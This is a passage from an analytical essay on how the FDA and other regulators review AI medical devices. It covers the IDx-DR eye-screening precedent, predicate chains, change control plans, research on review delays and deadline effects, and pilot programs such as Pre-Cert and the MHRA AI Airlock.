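The margin on sensitivity was thin, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 81.9%. The reading center also completed no grading for 35 participants, and if all of them had the disease, the sensitivity would have been 80.7%. But the software detected the disease in everyone at level 43 or above on the ETDRS scale, where level 35 already counted as more than mild. Most of the people it missed had less serious disease.

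### Six controls and no pass mark

The decision created a legal category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with six special controls. eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the FDA's regulations, has the full text. In short, the maker of any such device must:

1. document the software and its algorithms, including hazards, cybersecurity and the effect of the camera's hardware;
2. test it clinically under the expected conditions of use, report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
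3. provide training in how to take good images;
4. test what the training does for users' performance;
5. write a protocol that describes how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness;
6. put the trial results, the trial population and a set of warnings in the labeling.

Several of these requirements seem to be modeled on the IDx-DR submission. IDx had trained novices and tested their performance. It had photographed 24 people ten times each, with different operators and cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. It had also written a protocol for changes. Every competitor now has to supply the same kinds of evidence.

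None of the six controls contains a performance threshold, though. The 85% and 82.5% thresholds appear only in the earlier device's decision summary, so a company has to read that summary to learn how accurate its software must be.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added the controls to the published regulations in January 2022, nearly four years after the decision. By then the FDA had already cleared one rival to IDx-DR and one update of IDx-DR itself, so the eye-screening companies didn't have to wait for publication. RAPS's *FDA classifies slew of class II devices following de novo procedures*, a trade news report on a later batch of classification orders, nevertheless treats publication as the step that opens the 510(k) route.

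### The devices that followed

By July 2026 the FDA had made eight decisions on this type of device, according to Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. After the first, the FDA cleared four new versions of devices already on the market and three new competing devices.

Eyenuk, the first rival, began its trial of EyeArt when no predicate existed and designed the trial to support a De Novo request. After the IDx-DR decision, it could file a 510(k) instead. Innolitics' *EyeArt* shows how Eyenuk fitted its evidence to the precedent. Eyenuk analyzed 655 of the 942 people who consented. Under preset criteria, it excluded, among others, 122 people enrolled at retina clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, who would not have matched the intended users.

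EyeArt also gave a result that its predicate did not, for vision-threatening disease. Eyenuk argued that this second result did not change the intended use and that the clinical data supported it. Those data included 41 eyes with vision-threatening disease and a usable result across the trial's four groups, and the software detected the disease in 38 of them.

AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022, could work from one photograph per eye instead of two. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists the device's preset goals as 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and the lower confidence limit of each result had to exceed its goal. The lower confidence limits for the first device, IDx-DR, had been 81.9% and 86.9%. AEYE-DS's maker, AEYE Health, doesn't explain where its goals came from, but they are so close to IDx-DR's limits that they were probably based on them.

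AEYE-DS met both goals with one photograph per eye but narrowly missed the specificity goal with two. The FDA cleared it for use with either one or two photographs per eye. The company had argued that the consequence of the miss would be some unnecessary visits to an eye doctor.

In April 2024 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for a handheld camera as well. The predicate was now the company's own 2022 version, and the FDA's published summary reports two new trials without giving a pass mark for either. The newest device, iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, returned to IDx-DR, using a 2021 update as its predicate. According to Innolitics, the submission for that update included a new usability study and referred to the 2018 trial for clinical data, so a company filing in 2026 was still comparing its software with a device whose clinical data came from the original 819 patients.

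| Device and decision | Predicate | People | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, April 2018 | None (De Novo) | 819 | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| EyeArt, August 2020 | IDx-DR (2018) | 655 | 92.9–100% | 85.2–92.0% |
| AEYE-DS, November 2022, one photograph per eye | IDx-DR (2018) | 462 | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| AEYE-DS with handheld camera, April 2024 | AEYE-DS (2022) | 317 and 362 enrolled | 92% and 93% | 94% and 89% |
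| iPredict-DR, July 2026 | IDx-DR (2021) | 871 | 85.6% | 91.8% |

EyeArt's figures are ranges across four groups and count eyes, while the others count people.

The newest device, iPredict-DR, has the lowest sensitivity in the table. Its lower confidence limit, 80.3%, would have missed the goal that AEYE-DS had to meet in 2022, as would the handheld version's limits of 79% and 80%. The apparent drop in standards may partly reflect iHealthScreen's scoring method, which generally counted people with ungradable reference images as diseased and so tends to lower sensitivity. Under a similar assumption, IDx-DR's worst-case sensitivity was 80.7%. Whether iPredict-DR is better or worse than its predicate therefore depends on which of the predicate's figures is used, and the public record doesn't show which one the reviewer chose.

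Such gaps limit how much a later company can learn from the record. The FDA writes the summary of a De Novo decision, but the applicant writes the summary of a 510(k), and errors get through. The 510(k) summary that the FDA published for iPredict-DR puts ETDRS level 20 in both the healthy and the diseased group. This is presumably an error for "above level 20", and it is in the definition that a future competitor would want to copy.

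### Changes approved in advance

Companies want to improve their models after the sale, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness ordinarily needs a new 510(k). The protocol in IDx-DR's fifth control only helps a company tell when it needs one. With a predetermined change control plan, the company doesn't need a new 510(k) for the changes the plan covers. The plan sets out what will change, how the company will test each new version, and what result counts as a pass. For example, an eye-screening company might propose to add a second camera once the software had matched its old accuracy on a set number of patients.

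The FDA accepted predetermined change control plans for individual devices before it had a statute or final guidance on them. An early example was the plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training capture usable ultrasound images of the heart. The agency authorized the software through De Novo in February 2020. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In 2025, it published the regulation for Caption Guidance's device type, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System*.

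Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 and found change control plans in 28 (16.7%). Nearly all the companies with plans must have written them before the final guidance came out, when they had the statute, a draft of the guidance and earlier decisions to work from.

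The final guidance doesn't seem to have made the plans more popular. In Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), 12 of 86 authorizations, or 14%, included one. One reason may be that companies have another quick option, the Special 510(k), a shorter submission for certain changes to a company's own device. The median Special 510(k) took 29 days that quarter, compared with 170.5 days for a traditional 510(k). Companies seem to be returning with improvements more readily than before. Of 69 AI products for detection, diagnosis or triage in *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* (2023), only eight had come back to the FDA after an upgrade. The FDA had also run a pilot, called Pre-Cert, that tried vetting companies more than products.

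Approving changes to a model in advance limits what the agency learns from them. A reviewer sees how a change turned out when the company files a new 510(k) for it, but under a plan approved in advance, the reviewer evaluates the test before it is run and may never read the result.

### What is on the list

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorized. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of heart-imaging software, gives the total as 1,016 at the end of 2024. Innolitics counted 81 authorizations in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second. At that pace, about 330 a year, the total has probably passed 1,500.

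The mix of authorized devices has changed less than their number. Radiology accounted for 77% of the devices authorized up to 2023, 74% in 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026. The 510(k) route has accounted for about 95% or more of authorizations throughout.

Few families of devices are as orderly as eye screening. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates for 155 of the devices cleared in 2024, and 50 of the 141 contained no AI. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. Only 14 of the 141 served more than one of that year's devices, so most companies chose a predicate that nobody else was using. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) had found much the same for devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third of those devices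 traced back to a predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next.

The record doesn't always show which devices contain AI. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their 510(k) summaries. It found that 12.6% were advertised with AI abilities that the clearance did not cover, and it classed another 6.7% as debatable.

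Clinical evidence is often missing from the summaries too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices authorized up to 2023. Only 368 of the summaries (53%) described the type of study, and six of those studies were randomized trials. Of the 305 summaries that explained how the data were collected, 252 reported only retrospective data, meaning existing records or images. A short summary can leave out a study that the reviewer saw, so these figures overstate how often there was no evidence, but they are a fair measure of what the next company can learn from the file.

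Recalls give some idea of what went wrong after authorization. In the same 691 devices, the researchers counted 113 recalls affecting 40 products (5.8%), mostly because of software problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorization. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, though that doesn't prove a trial would have caught the faults. Recalls also miss many errors, since a radiologist who overrules a bad alert may never report it.

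### Drift, and the case for comparison

Critics of the 510(k) route worry about predicate drift, in which each device differs a little from the one before until the last has almost nothing in common with the first. For example, one product might measure a lung nodule after a radiologist has outlined it. A second draws the outline itself, a third finds the nodules, and a fourth estimates which ones are cancer. Each step might pass as a modest extension, but evidence that the first product measures nodules accurately is very little evidence that the fourth can recognize cancer. If the first company had tested its software on a hundred old scans from one hospital, regulators might also accept similarly weak evidence from its successors.

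Eye screening has mostly avoided this. The special controls call for clinical data, and all three rivals ran their own trials, with expert readers grading separate photographs on the ETDRS scale, so each device was tested against the disease as well as compared with its predicate. The kind of pass mark used for AEYE-DS would also help, because if each device's lower confidence limit had to exceed its predecessor's, that limit could never fall from one device to the next. But the FDA doesn't seem to have applied that rule consistently, given the lower limits it accepted in 2024 and 2026.

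Even in a chain without drift, two devices can each be equivalent to a third and still give different results for the same patient. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* makes this point about software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, where clearance does not establish "analytical comparability between contemporary devices" or "clinical benefit".

Controls can also fall behind what the agency has learned since it wrote them. The controls for DeepView, a burn-assessment device the FDA authorized in 2026, require a subgroup analysis, but the 2018 controls for eye-screening devices don't. IDx and AEYE Health reported subgroup results anyway, but a less careful applicant could point out that the binding text doesn't require them.

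The case for the system is that nobody should have to work out familiar risks from scratch. Almarie and colleagues found that in 2024 the median 510(k) for an AI device took 151 days and the median De Novo took 372. Some of that gap must come from the devices, since a new type is harder to judge whatever the route. IDx-DR's De Novo took only 89 days from filing, less than the median 510(k) six years later, although that count excludes the company's work before filing.

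In eye screening, companies that followed the precedent still ran their own trials. AEYE Health enrolled 531 people and iHealthScreen enrolled 922. But the precedent removed much of the guesswork about which patients to enroll, how to establish who was really ill and which results to report, and it let the reviewer compare two sets of results directly. This is a good use of precedent, and it depended on a solid first trial and on controls that required later companies to collect new data. Both are missing from a chain that starts with a product without AI and a summary without a study.

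### When no predicate fits

A generative AI product may have no predicate with the same intended use, which is the first thing the FDA compares. Suppose a company's software reads a chest X-ray and writes the full report a radiologist would write. Its closest predicates answer one fixed question, such as whether a lung has collapsed. Because the intended use is different, the FDA could well reject the comparison before looking at any data.

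The eye-screening controls wouldn't help much in evaluating software that writes reports. They require sensitivity and specificity for every result the device can give, and a written report can contain thousands of different statements, including some that nobody thought to test. IDx could show that its software gave the same answer ten times in a row, but a report-writing program may word the same finding differently each time, and someone has to decide which differences matter to a patient.

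The company could file a De Novo request, but the FDA would have to know enough about the risks to write special controls. The agency was still asking the public how to assess generative devices in August 2026. If the FDA doesn't know enough, the device stays in class III and needs premarket approval, a route that only three of the 691 devices authorized up to 2023 took.

A company in this position has a strong reason to claim less for its device. The FDA's two De Novo decisions on AI devices in the second quarter of 2026 both came with tight limits on use. One was for software that helps tell Parkinson's disease from two similar disorders on brain scans, and it is authorized only to supplement a neurologist's assessment. The two decisions took 328 and 485 days, a wait that the next company with each type of device should mostly avoid. The first authorized software for writing radiology reports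 may likewise cover only a few findings and require a radiologist to approve every sentence. The FDA would then write controls to suit that product, and a company whose software writes the whole report unsupervised might still have no predicate.

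## What the first applicant pays for the regulator's learning

The first company with a new type of device has to apply before anyone has settled what the application should contain, and its rivals can then copy the answer. Ariel Stern, a health economist at Harvard, estimated the resulting delay in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). She studied high-risk devices that need premarket approval, such as pacemakers and silicone breast implants. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the companies that followed them.

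### Stern's comparison

An earlier version of the study, in Stern's dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), uses data on 847 approved devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007, starting the year after the FDA gained authority over devices. The sample spans 249 product codes, the narrow groups into which the FDA sorts devices. To get the 34% figure, Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one filed after the FDA had approved the first. She adjusted for the company, the medical specialty, the year, expedited review and the number of approvals the company already had.

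Only the first device in a code had a significantly longer review. The second, third and fourth were no different from later ones, so most of the useful learning seems to have come from a single case. It's hard to say whether the FDA or the companies did the learning, because review time was measured from filing to decision, and the two sides usually exchange questions and answers at least twice in that period. A first applicant that needs months to run an unfamiliar test lengthens the review, as does a hesitant reviewer.

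Stern roughly estimated the cost of the delay. Companies in one survey spent an average of $94 million bringing a high-risk device to market. If that money could have earned 11.5% a year elsewhere, tying it up for another 7.2 months costs at least $6.7 million, or about 7% of the total. She also estimated a loss of about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue, but this estimate is less reliable. It is based on a report from Medtronic, the largest device company, that 38% of its 2013 revenue came from products introduced in the previous three years. One company's sales in one year may be a poor guide to how a single device earns money over its life.

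Pioneers also benefited from going first, with an average of 3.8 years alone on the market before the FDA approved a second device. But a company short of money may not be able to wait for that benefit. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower for pioneers than for later entrants, depending on how constraint was defined. The review delay may have deterred constrained companies, although inventing a new kind of heart device is expensive anyway.

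### New technology or unclear requirements

An implantable defibrillator gives the heart an electrical pulse when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The FDA approved the first one in 1984 and knew the technology well by 1997, when it began giving some new designs their own product codes. One of these codes was for devices with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. Even so, the FDA reviewed the first devices in these later codes slowly.

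Stern used cases like this to ask whether reviewers were slow because they didn't understand a technology or because nobody had settled what an application should contain. She sorted cardiovascular devices into eight families by function, such as stents and heart valves. A device could be first in its product code but belong to a family the FDA already knew. Being first in a code added 5.3 months to the review, or 7.2 months in a narrower comparison. She detected no further delay for devices that were also first in their family.

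Stern concludes that technological novelty has little to do with review times, but eight families are too few to establish that. She estimates about one month less review time for being first in a family, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 months either way, so the effect of novelty could easily be large. The FDA may also open a new code because a design raises real scientific questions, in which case the code itself partly measures novelty. It is safer to conclude that a new code can mean a slow review even when the basic technology is familiar.

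Her evidence on guidance is more direct. Drug-eluting stents are small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug to stop it from narrowing again. The FDA received its first application for one in 2002, but published its evaluation criteria only in 2008, when five had been submitted and it had already approved four. Stern compared review times before and after guidance for these stents and three other groups of devices:

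| Devices | Guidance published | Average review before | Average review after | Devices in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |

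Across all of these, Stern put the average fall at about 40%, or 6.1 months. However, only 15 of the 64 devices came after the guidance, and the later averages may be too low. She ended her main sample in 2007 because, among recent applications, only the quick ones would have reached approval. The guidance documents date from 2008 to 2010, so the same problem could affect this comparison. An agency also tends to write guidance once it understands a device, so reviews might have sped up then even without the guidance.

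Even so, the drop is interesting because these were established products, and the first companies to make them had gone through review years earlier. Whatever reviewers had learned from the first case, later companies apparently still gained from seeing the criteria in writing. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that Stern recommended publishing guidance for specific products sooner and meeting with companies earlier.

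All of these figures come from approved devices. Stern had no data on devices that companies abandoned before or during review. She notes that the FDA formally rejects almost no applications for premarket approval, but a company may test a device in patients and never apply. If unclear requirements made some pioneers give up, the 7.2-month gap understates the disadvantage of going first. The gap could also overstate it, if weak followers dropped out once they saw what the FDA had asked of the pioneer and only the strong ones were counted.

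The study doesn't show whether the longer reviews caught more faults, either. And it covers only premarket approval, which few AI devices go through.

### Why the first drug has it easier

Being first is a slight advantage for a drug. According to Stern, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and colleagues, found that the second drug for a disease spends just over a week longer under review than the first, a difference of about 1.2%. She found a similar pattern in 693 drugs, with each later place in the queue adding about 2%. On simple averages, the first drug in a disease group took less time than drugs overall (19.3 months against 23.5), while the first device in a product code took more time than devices overall (21.5 months against 18.1).

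Part of the explanation is pressure from patients, who want a drug approved quickly when their disease has no treatment. The pressure eases once many of them have something to take. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter recalls that AIDS activists swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing ddI. When they were angry about the price of AZT, a drug already on the market, they chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange instead.

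Patients presumably want new heart devices quickly as well, but the first device of its kind is less familiar to the FDA than the first drug for a disease. Drug applications have a standard set of sections and usually three phases of clinical trials, and the FDA received more than 10,000 of them between 1950 and 2004. Devices go into the body in hundreds of ways, and the rules allow many kinds of trial. Stern repeats another researcher's account of an extreme case, Acorn Cardiovascular, whose device helped to shrink enlarged hearts. In 2002 the company thought it was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

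### A regulator that learns by waiting

Carpenter's 2004 paper also contains a mathematical model of why a regulator delays approval. The regulator watches a series of trials in which a product either harms people or doesn't. The results depend on the product's true danger and on chance, and the regulator uses each one to update its estimate of the danger. At any point it can approve the product or wait for more evidence. Waiting has a downside because patients and companies want the product.

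A mistaken approval is worse, because the regulator can't easily undo it. The FDA can recall a drug, but by then the drug has hurt people and the public knows the FDA approved it. In Carpenter's model, the regulator therefore requires a product to look safer than it would need to be if its danger were known exactly. This extra margin shrinks as evidence accumulates and the regulator learns less from each additional month of waiting. Carpenter assumes the regulator is risk-neutral, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

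In the model, very quick approvals are rare, and some products wait forever even though the regulator cannot reject them. Frequent applicants get faster decisions because the regulator knows them better, and up to a point this holds even if their safety records are worse than average. Large companies can therefore do well without having captured the regulator.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* tested this idea on 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. It attributes large companies' faster approvals mainly to the FDA's familiarity with them and to their early entry into disease markets. Familiarity had a stronger effect when companies merged.

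A toy calculation based on the model's learning rule shows how precedent saves time. The numbers are invented. Let p be the variance of the regulator's estimate before the review, which measures how uncertain it is about the product. Let s be the variance, or noise, in one month's evidence, and let v be the variance at which the regulator is willing to decide. The review then takes T months:

T = s(1/v − 1/p)

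With s = 12, v = 0.5 and p = 2, the review takes 12 × (2 − 0.5) = 18 months. If the regulator has learned enough from an earlier product to lower p to 1, the review takes 12 × (2 − 1) = 12 months. The standard of certainty is the same in both cases, but the second company needs to supply less of the evidence.

A misleading precedent lowers p when it shouldn't. Suppose the new device only looks like the old one, and p should still be 2. The regulator stops after 12 months believing that it has reached a variance of 0.5, but the true figure is about 0.67. Its estimate is also biased toward the old device, because with p set at 1, the precedent still counts for half of the estimate after 12 months of new evidence. If the precedent made the new device look safer than it is, half of that error remains.

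Guidance can reduce s instead. If clear instructions lead companies to run better tests and s falls from 12 to 8, a pioneer with p = 2 also finishes in 12 months. This saving doesn't require the new product to resemble an old one, but the instructions have to specify the right tests.

### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline shortens T regardless of what the regulator knows. In the toy example, a regulator that starts with p = 2 and must decide after 12 months is left with the same variance of 0.67. Many regulators would face pressure to accept that, especially for frontier models, which may be outdated before an 18-month review ends.

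The FDA's drug reviewers have worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA had to finish 90% of its reviews on time or risk losing money for staff. It had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months to review any other, and Congress cut the 12 months to 10 in 1997.

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Their odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the finding and said their own analysis didn't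 support it.

Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the question again with a longer sample in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and found that approvals did pile up at the deadlines. Under the six-month limit, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before the deadlines, and when Congress moved the deadline for other drugs from 12 months to 10, their peak moved too.

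The safety results were similar to the 2008 results. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the disease and the company's experience.

The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should be at least as difficult to review as those approved just before it. That makes it less likely that the result only reflects easy drugs getting approved early and difficult ones running up against the deadline. I still expect some unmeasured differences between the drugs, because nobody assigned approval dates at random. The researchers suspect that the rush cuts short the last stage of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the label's warnings and the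 plans for managing risks.

Regulators also rush when they face no official deadline. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) describes a similar bunching of drug approvals at the end of the month and the end of the year. One remedy it proposes is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods would get another review before the final go-ahead.

A fast review can still be a good one. The FDA's Breakthrough Therapy program, launched in 2012, gives companies with promising drugs for serious conditions early and frequent advice from senior staff. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), published by ITIF, a think tank that favors faster approvals, summarizes a study that found the program brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards. Unlike a deadline, early advice can improve a company's evidence before it files.

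### Moving devices to lighter review

A regulator that has learned enough about a type of product can also ask for less. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower risk class between 1980 and 2015. He compared them before and after the move with similar types that stayed in their class or moved later. Companies found the timing of these moves hard to predict, which makes the comparison more convincing.

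Some device types moved from class III to class II, so new products of those types generally needed a 510(k) instead of premarket approval. Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315% relative to the comparison groups, and the number of companies entering with their first device rose by 600%. The increase in serious adverse events was not statistically significant, but there may have been a real increase that the data were too noisy to confirm.

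Other types, such as ventilator tubing, moved from class II to class I, where a company usually only has to register its facility. The number of new companies rose by 72%, and prices for outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%. Serious adverse events fell significantly.

The exact sizes of these effects deserve some caution. In Rogers's 2023 draft, the increase in new companies after a move to class I was 200% instead of 72%, and the fall in prices was 25%. The direction of the main results didn't change.

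Rogers attributes the safety improvement to companies becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave makers of class II devices substantial protection against lawsuits over injuries, and they lost it when their devices moved to class I. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which can't escape a big judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. When more devices later moved to class I, their makers had already lost this protection, and Rogers found no detectable change in safety.

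The age of the technology also mattered. Moving a device type to lighter review while people are still discovering how it fails can raise risks. The FDA chose many of the class II types because they had few reported adverse events, so Rogers's results are weak evidence about lighter review for a product nobody understands yet. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found evidence that the stricter device testing in the United States produced valuable information, and estimated that the European Union would benefit from more testing. Their results are compatible with Rogers's if testing is most valuable when a technology is new. This is harder to apply to AI devices, because a device type may be ten years old while the model inside the device was trained last month.

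A regulator may be unable to use the evidence it has for relaxing its requirements. The FDA took about ten years to move soft contact lenses out of class III, largely because the data it needed to justify the change were in manufacturers' confidential submissions.

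## What pilot programs and sandboxes teach

The FDA was slow to act on what it knew about soft contact lenses because companies had sent the data in confidence, to get their own products approved. In a pilot program, where an agency tries a new review method with selected companies for a limited time, the agency can collect evidence to answer its own questions. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator similarly observes firms as they test products in a supervised setting, sometimes under relaxed rules.

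In ordinary review, any company can file a submission, the law largely fixes what it must contain, and the agency decides on one product at the end. In a pilot, the agency chooses who takes part and can ask for things no submission would include, such as a day with the software team, and it usually publishes a report at the end. Despite its name, a sandbox often doesn't exempt participants from any of the usual rules.

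The table includes two UK regulators. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers the conduct of financial firms.

| Program | Participants | What the regulator sees | Rules relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 510(k) review | Any company that files | One product's submission | None |
| FDA Pre-Cert, 2017–2022 | 9 companies | Site visits and internal quality data | None; products still had an ordinary review |
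| MHRA AI Airlock, from 2024 | 4 products, then 7 | Companies' test results and expert workshops | None; the tests don't affect patients' care |
| FCA AI Live Testing, from 2025 | 7 firms, then 8 | Firms' tests in live markets | Existing rules still apply |
| FDA TEMPO, from 2026 | Up to about 40 companies | Data from patients' use of the devices | Some requirements for authorization before sale |
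| EU AI Act sandboxes | Set by each national authority | Tests under an agreed plan | Fines under the Act, if the company follows guidance in good faith |

### Judging the developer

Software companies can fix or improve a product every few weeks, but the FDA's device law dates from 1976. With the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, the agency explored whether it could shift some of its scrutiny from individual products to their developers. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a plan in which the FDA would appraise the company, decide whether a given product needed review before sale, conduct a shorter review if it did, and then check how the product performed in use. FDA official Brendan O'Leary said the aim was to "replace an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous", RAPS reported.

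The FDA picked nine companies from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. They were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The group ranged from some of the world's largest companies to Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software.

FDA staff visited companies or met them remotely, and talked to people in engineering, security, customer service and human resources. From these meetings, a workshop, public comments and the literature, they collected 250 measures of how well a company develops and maintains software. They sorted the measures into nine groups, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawn updates). In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA says that data on how a process had worked over time were more informative than the written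 procedure alone. That makes sense, since a company may not follow its written procedure for fixing bugs, even if the procedure is good.

The approach relied on the FDA's stated premise that good development processes lead to safe products. The report doesn't compare any company's measures with its recalls or injury reports. The nine companies were chosen partly for their commitment to quality, so they might not have differed enough for such a comparison. Good processes also don't guarantee that a company will stay in business to monitor its product. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the report came out.

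### The test against ordinary review

The FDA tested the idea in two ways. First, its staff took submissions they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. They concluded that a reviewer should get either a short statement that the company is precertified, with nothing further to check, or a detailed report to examine in depth. Summaries with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen the appraisals first-hand.

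One of the pilot's most useful findings was that the people who visited a company couldn't fit what they had learned into a page or two. For example, a colleague who reads that a company has "robust testing" still needs to know what the tests are.

Second, volunteers filed ordinary De Novo requests, and the FDA assembled "mock" packages for the same products from the appraisal and a shortened review to see whether they would give enough evidence for a decision. The real decision always came from the ordinary review, so a mistake in the mock review couldn't harm a patient. The design was also good because it compared two reviews of the same product, so differences between products couldn't distort the result.

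But the report doesn't give the number of products or how often the two methods led to the same decision. It says only that few devices were available and that the De Novo approach wasn't the best way to test the program. Even perfect agreement would have shown little with so few products. If ten mock reviews had all matched the ordinary ones, the two methods could still disagree on up to 26% of products, at the 95% confidence level.

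### Why the FDA stopped

The sample was small partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a US agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or organizations. The FDA had nine participants, just under that limit.

The FDA also confined formal use of the method to De Novo requests, which cover only new types of device, so it couldn't try the method on many devices. If a request had succeeded, any special controls written for the pilot company would have applied to the whole device type. They would have bound every later competitor, including companies the FDA had never appraised.

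The FDA couldn't require pilot participants to hand over anything that the law didn't already demand. The companies volunteered a lot of information, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to turn it into a consistent method.

The FDA concluded that the Pre-Cert program wasn't practical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Early in the pilot, Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* had already reported that at least one medical technology group wanted the agency to get approval from Congress first.

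But new legislation wouldn't have solved every problem. The FDA had begun the appraisals without fixed criteria because it didn't want to settle the design too early, and the results were too vague to support a decision about a product. It also found that an appraisal couldn't replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of individual devices for all moderate-risk products. Even among low-risk devices, it couldn't yet say which would be safe to sell after an appraisal alone.

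Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the agency should try precertification again, with more support from Congress. A second attempt would be more convincing if the FDA settled the criteria first and then checked whether companies with good scores had fewer faulty products. The change control plans that Congress wrote into law soon after the pilot ended are a smaller change than precertification, since the FDA still reviews each device.

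### The AI Airlock

The MHRA's AI Airlock had the narrower aim of finding where the UK's existing rules fit AI medical devices badly. Taking part is "not a route to market", according to Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA’s AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer*, and companies pay for their own tests.

About 40 companies and institutions applied for the first round. The MHRA chose five, one of which became insolvent, and the other four finished in March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), they tested the following:

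- Philips used a large language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports, and tried using a language model to judge the quality of such text.
- AutoMedica tested whether a chatbot made fewer things up when it had to look up its answers in official clinical guidelines.
- OncoFlow compared ways to explain the output of a cancer-care tool to different users.
- Newton's Tree monitored the use of an AI radiology tool in 180 reports at two hospital sites, and found signs at one of them that staff relied on it too much.

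The most striking result was AutoMedica's, where a baseline model made something up 23 times on 436 medical questions and the version with guidelines never did. That version's true rate of made-up answers could still be about 0.7%, or one in 145, and real doctors may ask harder questions. The MHRA's report recommends encouraging this kind of safeguard in official guidance.

The MHRA team hadn't seen the companies' test datasets or reviewed their technical files, some of which didn't exist yet. The agency considered this appropriate because it was exploring problems with the rules, not deciding whether to approve a product. That is a fair defense of the exploratory work, but a weaker defense of recommending that a particular technique go into guidance. In the report, an insight counts as high-confidence if company test data and workshop discussion both support it, though neither is an independent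 check of the data.

The MHRA selected seven of the 51 applications to the second round. Three products went through technical tests and a workshop, and the other four had only workshops. "Real-world" testing in this round meant using retrospective or synthetic data, or running a product alongside normal care without influencing it.

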